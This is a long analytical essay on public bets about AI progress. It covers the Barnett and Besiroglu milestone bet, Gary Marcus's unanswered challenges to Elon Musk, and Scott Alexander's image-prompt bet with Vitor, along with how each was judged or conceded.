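The small number of takers is weak evidence about what people believed. Money has little value to someone who expects to be dead, or to live in a world where it no longer matters, by the time the bet pays out. Even a counterparty who won the 2030 bet and survived would have tied up $1,500 for almost eight years to gain $500, a return of less than 4% a year, and one reader noted that an index fund would probably do better. When a reader suggested that the small number of takers showed a gap between stated and actual beliefs, Barnett said the simpler explanation was that most people, himself included, had not looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak some were.

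Some readers recommended that the optimist pay first, as Caplan had in his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. Under the terms Caplan published, he wins if biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface in 2030. He also wins if someone in control of an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, because Yudkowsky was betting on AI that was not aligned with human purposes. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet.

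But paying the pessimist first makes the bet look much like a loan. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Another commenter pointed out that Caplan was also betting on Yudkowsky's ability and willingness to repay. If the pessimist spends the money, the optimist has to rely on the pessimist's future income to be repaid. A pessimist who saves the money for repayment gets little benefit from being paid early.

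The 2017 bet is also poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence. He said the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about 2030.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a newer and more informative bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Colburn is in effect borrowing at more than 19% a year above inflation. If he could earn a real 3% on the money over four years, he would break even at about a 44% chance of doom, compared with about 27% for Yudkowsky's thirteen-year version. Caplan remarks that he has never met anyone who expects AI to end the world and claims to be borrowing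 heavily to enjoy the time left. It is fair to ask such people why they aren't, but few lenders would offer large loans on those terms, and someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe has reasons to stay solvent.

It is less clear that the bet on the seven milestones needed this remedy. None of the milestones is a catastrophe, and $500 would still be worth having if a program became very good at math. One person who accepted the bet said he was betting on frightening progress towards a sudden takeoff, not on the takeoff itself.

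As a different remedy for long delays, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to use, for two years at a time, a kind of contract that Tamay Besiroglu (2022) had proposed in *Tamay's Shortform*. After a few years, two bettors privately report their current probabilities to an intermediary. If they want to stop, they settle according to how far the average has moved from the original odds. To discourage lying, each must accept a follow-up bet at the odds he reports. For example, if Ana bets at 50% that an event will happen, Ben bets against her, and they later report 80% and 40%, the average is 60% and Ana receives a partial payment. A commenter objected that the average can move even if nobody has changed their mind. If Ana had believed 90% all along and Ben 45%, honest reports would average 67.5% and Ana would collect.

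### From break-even to concession

Within months, Barnett became less confident that he would win. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored just over 50% on MATH. The best earlier result he knew of was 6.9%. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which meant he now expected only to break even on each.

Barnett blamed his misreading of the benchmark more than the speed of AI progress. When he downloaded the MATH problems, he found that many were routine exercises, some simple enough for the calculator website Wolfram Alpha to solve. The 6.9% had come from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an old and small model. A reader who had bet against him agreed that existing models could already have done better, but thought this was a reason to expect faster progress. The reader offered to replace MATH with a harder benchmark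 and bet again at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he had been too careless the first time.

His broader views also changed. In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, he wrote that he had never meant to become known as "a long AI timelines guy". Using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could reason over long sequences more easily than he had thought. He had also underestimated the returns to scaling and how quickly companies might spend $10 billion or more on training. His median date for AI that makes the world economy grow by over 30% a year was now about 2047, and he thought the single most likely date was around 2035.

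In March 2023 he went through the seven milestones again:

- **MMLU:** Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. He now thought that 80% would not show much competence. A reader objected that ordinary people score only about 35%.
- **Training cost:** Computing for the largest runs had been doubling every six months. Another three and a half years of this would multiply it by 128, enough to pass the threshold easily.
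- **MATH:** He estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical intuition.
- **APPS:** DeepMind's paper on its AlphaCode system had shown that an incorrect program could pass all the tests for a problem. He had missed this.
- **IMO gold:** He accepted a suggestion that Christiano had exaggerated how hard a gold medal was.
- **Dishes:** He still thought that he and Besiroglu were fundamentally right.
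- **Tesla:** He had wanted a standard close to human driving, but had not considered that most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, eleven months after making the offer. He did not think he had lost yet, but he thought he very likely would, and that a win would probably rest on an uninteresting technicality. People were already saying he had lost, and he did not look forward to hearing it for years. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both men paid. One winner accepted the early settlement on the condition that he could return the money if the bet unexpectedly turned out the other way, and promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

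Barnett conceded early, so onlookers got a revised forecast rather than a result. One reader argued that if a win for Barnett would have refuted short timelines, his concession should count in favor of the original claim, and he should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that his forecast depended on the kind of AI. His median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for an AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for one that radically transforms human life. His willingness to concede shows that he took the evidence seriously. By the time of *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he was arguing for short timelines against a colleague at Epoch AI, and he had also bet against Caplan on AI's exam results.

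### The milestones at the end of 2025

Neither man waited for the bet to resolve, but it can still be checked against its written terms. In early 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version. Barnett had commented there that they would almost certainly lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the benchmarks, and something like this did happen for part of the list.

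AI systems reached the MATH threshold in May 2024, when Google reported 91.1% for a math-specialized version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model generated 256 solutions to each problem and selected one, without running code or using other tools. The bet required success on the first attempt only for the APPS milestone, so this score met the threshold. That September, OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model with a single answer per problem.

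In July 2025, the results that led Christiano to concede his own bet also met the IMO milestone. Like him, Barnett and Besiroglu had not required an open-source system. With two milestones met, Tomás B. and Helm-Burger had won on the ordinary reading of the terms, more than five months before the first deadline. Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded before either milestone was met.

The MATH scores could still be contested, because the problems come from old contests that are easy to find online and the terms exclude any score from a model that trained on test questions. In the comments on the bet offer, one person linked to a study in which models did worse on MATH problems after researchers changed the numbers. Another replied that the original numbers are often chosen so that the problem works out neatly, so changing them can make it harder for anyone. He also cited a newly written set of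 simpler word problems, on which GPT and Claude models showed little sign of having memorized the older set. If a judge had rejected every MATH score, the result would have depended on the other five milestones.

It is still unclear whether the MMLU and training-cost milestones have been met on the bet's written terms, although some readers thought in March 2023 that both practically had been. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and Barnett pointed out that a high average does not establish this. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology. A system that answers correctly loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong, so it may be impossible to score above 80% in virology without reproducing the key's errors.

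No model came close to the training-cost milestone's limit of 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1/2,000 of the limit, to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. Tamay Besiroglu has estimated that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about five more years. Grok 4 came much closer to the $1 billion limit. At $3 an hour for a chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $1 billion buys roughly the amount of compute in Epoch AI's estimate. Cheaper rental or more efficient use of the chips would put Grok 4 well below the limit, so the result depends on assumptions that the two sides would have had to negotiate. Barnett had already clarified one point when a reader suggested that a £900 million British supercomputer might meet the condition. He replied that the limit applied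 to the cost of a single training run, not the cost of the machine.

APPS is the clearest case of a test that went out of use. By 2025 the developers of the leading models had largely moved on to newer programming benchmarks and no longer reported the competition-level score the bet required. Their models might well have passed, but the terms required a public document.

The dish-handling milestone was not met, as Barnett expected. Robot makers released videos of their machines handling dishes, but the bet's terms excluded videos without a failure rate, and none of the companies demonstrated the whole job at nearly human speed with errors in under 1% of tests. The driving milestone depended on how often Tesla's software would have made a major mistake without a supervising driver, including mistakes that would only have stopped the car from reaching its destination. Tesla's published safety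 statistics counted collisions in cars with a driver supervising, so this milestone was not measured as written.

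## Gary Marcus's large offers that found no counterparty

Gary Marcus twice challenged Elon Musk to a bet. Marcus's supporters raised the first offer to $500,000 and the second to $10 million, but Musk answered neither. Barnett and Besiroglu, who offered stakes of up to $1,000, found two takers.

### The 2022 offer

At the end of May 2022, Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus replied the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by then.

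Marcus's main technical argument was that deep learning handles common situations well, because it has many examples to learn from, but struggles with rare ones, so AI looks closer to finished than it is. A few weeks earlier, for example, a Tesla responding to its "summon" feature had crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. People can reason through a situation they have never seen, but Marcus thought AI would need new techniques to do so. He thought the problem could be solved, but doubted that seven years was long enough to invent the techniques, combine them and get them out of the laboratory. He also reminded Musk that Musk had said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since.

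Marcus defined AGI as any flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who coined the term in its current sense, said he was happy with this. To make it practical, Marcus adapted five tests that he and Ernest Davis had just written for someone working with Metaculus. He predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

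1. watch a film and explain accurately what is happening, who the characters are and what drives them
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in any kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
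5. translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the five tests. Marcus reasoned that passing one or two would not show that an AI was general. In June 2024 he added, as a clarification, that a single system had to pass all three. The original terms didn't require this, though it fits his reasoning. The requirement may matter less than it seems, because four of the tests need no robot and one language model could in principle pass all four.

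Marcus named no judge, set no pass marks, and did not specify whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year. He invited Musk to get in touch so they could agree on the ground rules.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's $100,000, and other supporters soon brought the total to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the challenge in Fortune on 3 June. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) that people who discuss AGI traditionally reinvent its definition every time. Musk never proposed his own definition, and a week after the letter Marcus still had no reply.

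### How the five tests stand

Nobody accepted the bet, so nobody has to rule on the tests, but forecasters have kept estimating whether AI will pass them before 2030.

Forecasters are most confident about films and novels. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* stood at 99%, as did the matching question about films. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, concluded that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading test by the end of the year. It is hard to be more definite without a pass mark. On Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, one trader argued that a chatbot fed with study guides and term papers should be able to explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands at least as well as an average middle-school pupil. A fair test would therefore need a new novel that nobody had written about and an agreed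 standard for the answers. The film test has the same problem. Marcus made that test harder in 2024, when he asked for an AI that could follow the twists of an unfamiliar film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or made-up details.

The code test depends on what "bug-free" means. If each line has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug, only about 37% of 10,000-line programs will have none. For 95% to have none, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 195,000 lines. A reader of Marcus's letter asked who could write that much code without a bug, and thought the tests as a whole described superhuman intelligence. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* replaced the original wording, which its creator called silly and untestable. It stood at 80% in July 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave the code test 95% in November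 2025, up from 88% a year earlier, so they presumably expect a judge to tolerate some bugs.

AI has become better at programming. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time looked clearly too low by early March. But Marcus required AI to succeed reliably, and succeeding half the time falls well short of that.

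Confidence has risen most on the proof test. Metaculus forecasters gave it an 83% chance in October 2024, and by August 2026 Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* stood at 95.8%. The Olympiad results don't settle it, since people did the translating for AlphaProof in 2024 and the gold-level systems of 2025 wrote in prose. *Hurtling through 2026* also describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems in 2026, but finding a new proof is a different task from translating someone else's. Taken literally, "arbitrary" would make the test impossible, since some published proofs are wrong and have no valid translation. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take* instead requires success on 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to the main preprint server in 2029. Traders gave that an 83% chance in May 2026.

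The exception is cooking, where Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* stood at 26% in September 2025, almost unchanged from 27% in October 2024. Barnett wrote the question, and its criteria resemble those of the dish-handling milestone in his own bet, which no robot had met by the end of 2025. According to Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, a robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes across at least three kitchens not seen in training. It may spend up to a week learning where things are. It must then cook in no more than 130% of a professional's time and fail on no more than 1% of dishes.

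Twenty dishes are too few to establish that failure rate. A robot that spoils one dish in twenty would still make twenty good dishes in a row about 36% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 dishes without a failure.

Even if AI fails the cooking test, Marcus wins the bet only if it also fails at least two of the four tests that need no robot. If the tests are independent, the forecasts from late 2024 imply about a 98% chance that AI passes at least three. Metaculus forecasters who were asked about this directly gave 96% in January 2025. At that probability, Musk's side of an even-odds $100,000 bet would be worth about $92,000 on average. The question's headline doesn't mention Marcus's single-system condition, and a strict judge could lower the figure further, but Marcus would need a very strict judge to become the favorite.

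Musk could also win this bet even if his forecast turned out wrong. In 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system, under the site's own definition, was November 2030, after Marcus's deadline. Forecasters thus expect AI to pass Marcus's tests before it meets that definition. Marcus chose tests that he thought only a general intelligence could pass, but most of them now look passable without one.

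### The 2024 offer

In April 2024, Musk made a bolder forecast in a live conversation on X, guessing that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist "probably around the end of next year", according to Marcus in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk reasoned that the amount of AI hardware coming into use was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months. His reasoning resembles a scaling proponent's, although he was also counting on "many, many software breakthroughs".

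Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor and the head of ingk.com, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't reply, and his staff didn't answer when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

A few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He argued that he and Hankejh could win by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not, and he thought there might be thousands or even millions. Some of his examples, such as riding a mountain bike through a forest and cleaning an unfamiliar house, are hardly intellectual work, so they wouldn't count on his own reading. But he also listed persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries.

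Readers of Marcus's open letter questioned how the bet would be settled. One said that being smarter than "any" individual human could be an extremely low bar, since some people have severe mental disabilities, and that the bet would be meaningless without an objective test. A reply that appears to be from Marcus agreed that the weaker reading wasn't worth betting on, but said that Musk had made a similar claim on Joe Rogan's podcast and probably meant the stronger one. Another reader expected some halfway reasonable people to argue by the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived, and wondered how Marcus would get Musk to admit that it hadn't.

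The deadline passed without an AI that could do all human intellectual work. *2025 in AI predictions* judged Musk's forecast mostly false. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* had put the chance of AGI arriving in 2025 at 4% that November. Marcus read the terms as requiring only a single exception, and on that reading he and Hankejh would have won easily. Musk had already extended his forecast before the deadline. Marcus, quoted by Mind Matters, recalls him saying at a later event that AI would be able to do anything a human can, "possibly within the next year or two".

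### What Musk's silence shows

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecasts, and otherwise admit that they were off-the-cuff hunches. The Next Web (2022) likewise presented the offer as a challenge to "the world's richest blusterer" to back his words with money.

The odds lend this argument some support. Marcus appears to have offered even odds, and Musk had called both outcomes probable. Someone with a 30% forecast could reasonably decline Barnett's 3:1 terms, but Musk could not decline Marcus's offer on the same grounds.

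Musk had little reason to care about the money, which Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called "chump change" for him. Half a million dollars is to someone with $200 billion what 25 cents is to someone with $100,000. One reader of the 2024 letter suggested staking 1% of his own net worth against 0.1% of Musk's, which would have made the sum noticeable. With so little at stake, Musk also had little to lose, so money alone doesn't explain his silence. He may have ignored the offer because accepting would have taken time and given a critic more publicity, whatever he believed about AI.

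Marcus had also written the terms himself. Someone could expect AGI by 2029 but not expect a robot cook or flawless software, or not trust an unnamed judge to recognize them. This excuses Musk less in 2022, when Marcus invited him to negotiate and he could have proposed other tests. In 2024, Marcus interpreted Musk's words so strictly that he wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." A sincere optimist might well have refused those terms too. Musk's silence is therefore better evidence that he wouldn't defend the strongest reading of his words than that he didn't believe any version of them.

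A refusal that everyone expected is also limited evidence of what the refuser believes. After the 2024 offer, one of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market, which gave a 93% chance that Musk would not accept. Suppose an onlooker agreed with the market, thought it 50% likely that Musk believed his own forecast, and assumed he would accept only if he believed it. Musk's silence should then lower that 50% to (0.50 − 0.07)/0.93, or about 46%. If Musk might also have accepted for the publicity without believing his forecast, the drop should be even smaller.

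An unanswered offer is also weak evidence of the proposer's confidence, because he loses nothing unless somebody accepts. Marcus, among others, expected Musk to refuse in 2024, and Hankejh, rather than Marcus, raised the stake from $1 million to $10 million. Marcus took on a real risk that December, when he agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The bet covered ten tasks drawn partly from these two offers, but left out cooking and the other physical tasks.

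## The 2022 bet on image prompts and its three rulings

Scott Alexander's bet with Vitor, a reader who thought image generators had no internal model of the world, involved far less money than Marcus's challenges to Musk, but it had a counterparty, a fixed test and a named judge, and it ran to its deadline. People ruled on it in September 2022, January 2024 and June 2025. They argued less about AI than about details of the pictures, such as whether a globe on a llama's rear counted as a bell and whether a basketball was red or orange.

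### The terms

Alexander proposed the terms in June 2022 and reprinted them three years later in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the two would give five prompts to the best image generator available. Alexander would decide which one was best, and if neither of them had access to it, they could ask somebody who did. Each prompt named a style and a scene:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
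2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. If they disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer known for his essays on scaling, would judge. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog, win or lose.

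The stake was almost certainly $100. The terms as Alexander reprinted them give that amount, he asked Vitor for it at the end, and Vitor did not dispute it when he conceded. In 2022 Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, wrote that Alexander stood to win $3,000. It did not explain the figure, and the source is unclear.

The odds were even and neither bettor published a probability, so it is clear only that Alexander thought a pass by mid-2025 was more likely than not and Vitor thought the opposite.

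### What ten tries are worth

Shortly after making the bet, Vitor realized that he had agreed to generous terms. Taking only the best image made the AI's job too easy, he wrote in a comment on an essay by Marcus, but he did not think this was a reason to pull out. He didn't think the bet would settle the question scientifically, but he valued it because it made people state their intuitions in a form that could turn out wrong and made it harder for them to change their standards afterwards.

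The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model draws a fully correct image one time in ten, whatever the prompt. The chance that all ten images for a prompt are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the model passes each prompt about 65% of the time. It then has about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning. With only one image per prompt, its chance of winning would have been less than 1%. With ten, a model that gets about one image in fifteen right has an even chance of winning.

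The requirement that every detail be correct made up for some of this, but a model could still meet it by luck. The raven prompt has about five details to get right: the style, the woman in the library, the raven, its place on her shoulder and the key in its mouth. If a model gets each detail right 63% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right about one time in ten. Alexander would still have been the favorite to win with such a model, even though about nine in ten of its pictures would contain a mistake.

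Alexander's right to choose the model also helped him, because the terms didn't forbid trying several before choosing. If four models each had an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass was 76%.

### September 2022: Alexander claims an early win

Three months after making the bet, Alexander declared it over in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Researchers, employees and beta testers had helped him run the prompts on newer models, and Google had given special permission to use its models. By his count, Google's Imagen passed three prompts: the cat, the llama and the farmer. Parti, another Google model, passed two. It also drew a third scene correctly in its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none, and he forgot to test Midjourney.

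Google had announced Imagen in May, before Alexander and Vitor made the bet. Alexander concluded that AI had probably reached the required level by then, and that he had just needed three months to persuade someone at Google to run his prompts. If he was right, the two had bet on the abilities of an existing system that neither could use, and a quick win would be weak evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

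The claim had problems even on Alexander's own account. The terms called for a test in June 2025, so no result from 2022 could win the bet, although a later model would probably have done at least as well. Imagen also would not generate people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. This affected the farmer prompt most. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt" at a robot farmer, and reasoned that Imagen would have drawn a good farmer if he had not asked for a robot. That may well be true, but the picture didn't show it. In the same essay, he gave DALL-E 2 no credit for a farmer standing in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

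Commenters objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had ten of his company's raters judge whether each Imagen picture matched its prompt. Nine approved one of the cat pictures, and seven approved each of two others. They split five to five on the best llama picture. Those who rejected it doubted that the globe on the llama's rear was a bell or that it was attached to the llama, or thought the rider looked like a teenager rather than a child. Imagen clearly failed the raven, fox and farmer prompts. No rater thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

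The company concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed and that the bet should stay open. The tie on the llama prompt did not affect this, because a pass there would have given Imagen only two, and Alexander also needed the farmer prompt, where he had no support. In a blind comparison, twenty raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's pictures to Imagen's on the farmer prompt, which Alexander had passed for Imagen and failed for DALL-E 2.

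Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompt from the picture alone, which was a stricter test than the bet required. Nobody guessed that the robot with the cat was in a factory, yet nine out of ten raters accepted that picture once they knew the prompt. People describing a picture leave out much of what they see, so guesses that contradict the prompt are better evidence of a flaw than guesses that omit part of it. Raters said the raven was on the robot's head and took the key for a cane or an umbrella, and one said the llama's bell hung around its neck.

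Alexander accepted the verdict. In his retraction, quoted on the wiki page *Edwin Chen*, he wrote that most people thought one or two of the images matched, not three. He added the retracted claim to his public list of mistakes and considered the bet still on.

### January 2024: DALL-E 3 falls one short

The second ruling settled a question in Alexander's prediction contest for 2023, not the bet itself. The contest had asked whether an AI would win the bet by the end of that year. Chen's company ran the test, even though the bet's terms named Gwern as judge.

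Most forecasters expected Alexander to win. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters collectively gave a 90% chance that a model would pass to Chen's satisfaction. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction market users gave 62%.

Chen reported the result in January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024). His team generated ten images for each prompt with each model, this time using the original prompts with humans in them, and five raters judged every image. Midjourney got none of its fifty images right. DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cats and two of its ten farmers right, but none of its llamas, ravens or foxes. It had passed two prompts, and Alexander needed three.

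The Metaculus forecasters had given this outcome only a 10% chance, while the markets had given it 38%. The result therefore favored the markets by a factor of 3.8, or about 1.9 bits, although the two figures may come from different dates. Both groups were forecasting a judge's standards as well as an AI's ability, and they may have misjudged the standards more. Some market users were furious with Chen, and one called him an asshole. But he was an unlikely person to accuse of bias against AI. In 2022 his company had predicted that models would soon get all five prompts right, and in January 2024 he was still confident that Alexander would win by 2025.

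Two of the fox pictures came close enough that Chen showed them, without the prompt, to raters whose job was to write detailed descriptions for image models. In one picture, the raters saw a fox in red lipstick floating beside an astronaut who wasn't holding it. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but one rater saw a cherry in its mouth and another saw a tongue. DALL-E 3 could draw the lipstick and the astronaut holding the fox separately, but it never drew both in the same picture, and a single picture with both would have reversed the ruling.

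A different batch of images might also have reversed the result. DALL-E 3 failed on all thirty images for the three prompts it missed. If its true success rate on each of those prompts was 10%, it would fail all thirty only about 4% of the time, so its rate was probably lower. But if the rate was 3%, it would do so about 40% of the time. At that rate, and given its results on the cat and farmer prompts, a new set of fifty images would have had a slightly better than even chance of winning the bet.

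DALL-E 3 drew eleven correct images out of fifty, or 22%. A model with that success rate on every one of the five prompts would have won more than 99% of the time, but DALL-E 3 failed because nine of its eleven successes were pictures of the cat. Ten tries per prompt help a model that is mediocre at everything much more than one that is excellent at a single scene and hopeless at others. A model could produce up to twenty correct images and still lose if they all came from two prompts, so one Astral Codex Ten reader was wrong to later summarize Vitor's side of the bet as a prediction of two or fewer successes in fifty images.

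### Late 2024: Imagen 3 and no judge

A model may have passed by the end of 2024, but nobody ruled on it. A reader claimed on the chat service Discord that a version of Google's Imagen had met the terms in September, but he didn't post the results publicly and could not remember all the details. In December someone else ran the prompts on Imagen 3 and counted four of the five as passes, all but the raven prompt, even though the model had drawn at most four images for each.

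Alexander judged the December pictures himself and passed three: the cat, the farmer and, for the first time since his retraction, the llama. He thought the fox still had no lipstick. Either count was enough to win. But the last time he had counted three passes, the raters had found only one, so his judgment was weak evidence of how a panel would have ruled. According to Astral Codex Ten, he tried unsuccessfully to contact Chen for confirmation and decided to wait for the deadline.

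The terms also required waiting. Vitor could still have challenged any result from 2024, and Alexander could repeat the test with a better model the following June.

### June 2025: GPT-4o passes all five

On 1 June 2025 a reader generated the pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander judged all five correct and wrote that the model had produced each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". The table shows the results for each set of pictures up to then.

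| Prompt | Imagen, 2022: Alexander | Imagen, 2022: Surge AI | DALL-E 3, 2024: Chen | Imagen 3, 2024: Alexander | GPT-4o, 2025: Alexander and Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Fail | Pass |
| Cat | Pass | Pass | Pass (9 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Pass | Split 5 to 5 | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Fox | Fail | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer | Pass | Fail | Pass (2 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
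| **Total** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

GPT-4o's margin was much larger than the total suggests, because it used one image per prompt when the terms allowed ten. A model that draws one image in ten correctly would get all five prompts right with one image each only once in 100,000 attempts. If the five pictures were a fair sample and all the prompts were equally hard, GPT-4o's success rate was very probably above 55%. This depends on the reader's account of making the pictures, but anyone with access to ChatGPT could check it, whereas in 2022 only people with special access could run Imagen.

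Alexander later thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he described as blundering about and getting some pictures right by coincidence. His terms would have let him win with such a model. He was fortunate, in a way, that the judges were strict, since a win in 2022 or 2024 would have been much less convincing.

No panel of raters judged the 2025 pictures, and several of Astral Codex Ten's readers criticized them. One said that the lines in the stained glass didn't join up like the metal strips in a real window, and that the fox had no snout. Another thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room. The basketball's color was again in dispute. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, which changes how colors look, but some readers still saw an orange ball.

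These complaints are reasonable under a rule that required every detail to be correct. But to deny Alexander the win, a judge would have had to uphold complaints against at least three of the pictures, and even then GPT-4o would have had nine more tries at each of those prompts.

### The concession

Vitor conceded in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the terms had pointed in the right direction but the examples were a bit too easy. He also thought he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot". He still held his wider view that AI struggles to follow several instructions at once. He rejected the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat patterns from their training data, although Alexander's essay had introduced him as an example of someone who held it. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus also granted that Alexander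 had won the specifics of the bet but denied that this showed AI had mastered compositionality.

"If we had set a two-year time period, I would have won," Vitor wrote. This is plausible, because the two years would have ended in June 2024, five months after DALL-E 3 fell short, but it isn't certain, because nobody held another formal test that spring. One reader thought the result was close to a tie, since earlier attempts had failed, and that neither bettor needed to change his mind much. Others replied that Imagen 3 had already passed in December and that GPT-4o had done far more than the terms required.

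The delay counts against the forecast Alexander made before the bet, that problems like these would disappear after a few months of research. By the raters' standards, that took at least a year and a half, and the first result that both he and the appointed judge accepted came after three years. He won because the bet's deadline was much later than his forecast.

Vitor complained mainly about how Alexander had treated him. In September 2022 he woke up to hundreds of comments discussing a bet that was apparently over, though nobody had asked whether he agreed. He found it hard to object under that social pressure, since he had no blog or company of his own. He felt that Alexander had used him as a prop while saving the real exchange of ideas for better-known people. He also complained that Alexander had apologized to several famous people after the retraction but never to him. The retraction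 did include "Sorry to Vitor and others", but that was one line in a public post, and Alexander had not written to him about the claim beforehand.

Alexander and Vitor also disagreed about whether they had agreed to let robots stand in for humans. Alexander wrote in his 2025 essay that they had. Vitor replied that they had not, and that Alexander had simply made the change himself. Alexander's 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten supports Vitor, since it describes the robots as a demand that was "not-in-the-original-bet". The change did not affect the final result, because GPT-4o could draw people.

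In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander reported the concession and accepted the criticism. He acknowledged that he had shifted the terms slightly to suit the models' limits, and that he had claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologized and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behavior in "a real bet against a real person who deserved to be consulted", and apologized.

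## Whether the five prompts showed that image models handle compositionality

In the first line of his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander said his bet with Vitor was about whether AI would "master image compositionality" by June 2025. Five correct pictures won him the bet, but they are a small sample of the scenes someone could request. Marcus replied the next day, in July 2025, that Alexander had proved a modest claim and then celebrated a much bolder one. He granted that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but did not accept that it had learned to combine parts in general.

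### Marcus's case

Marcus had stayed out of the 2022 bet because he thought it was stupid. The prompts were public, so they could end up in a model's training data, and a company can always produce extra examples to fix a failure it knows about. He called such fixes Band-Aids that work for one problem but not the next. He also argued from psychology that one right answer rarely reveals how somebody reached it, because many processes could have produced it.

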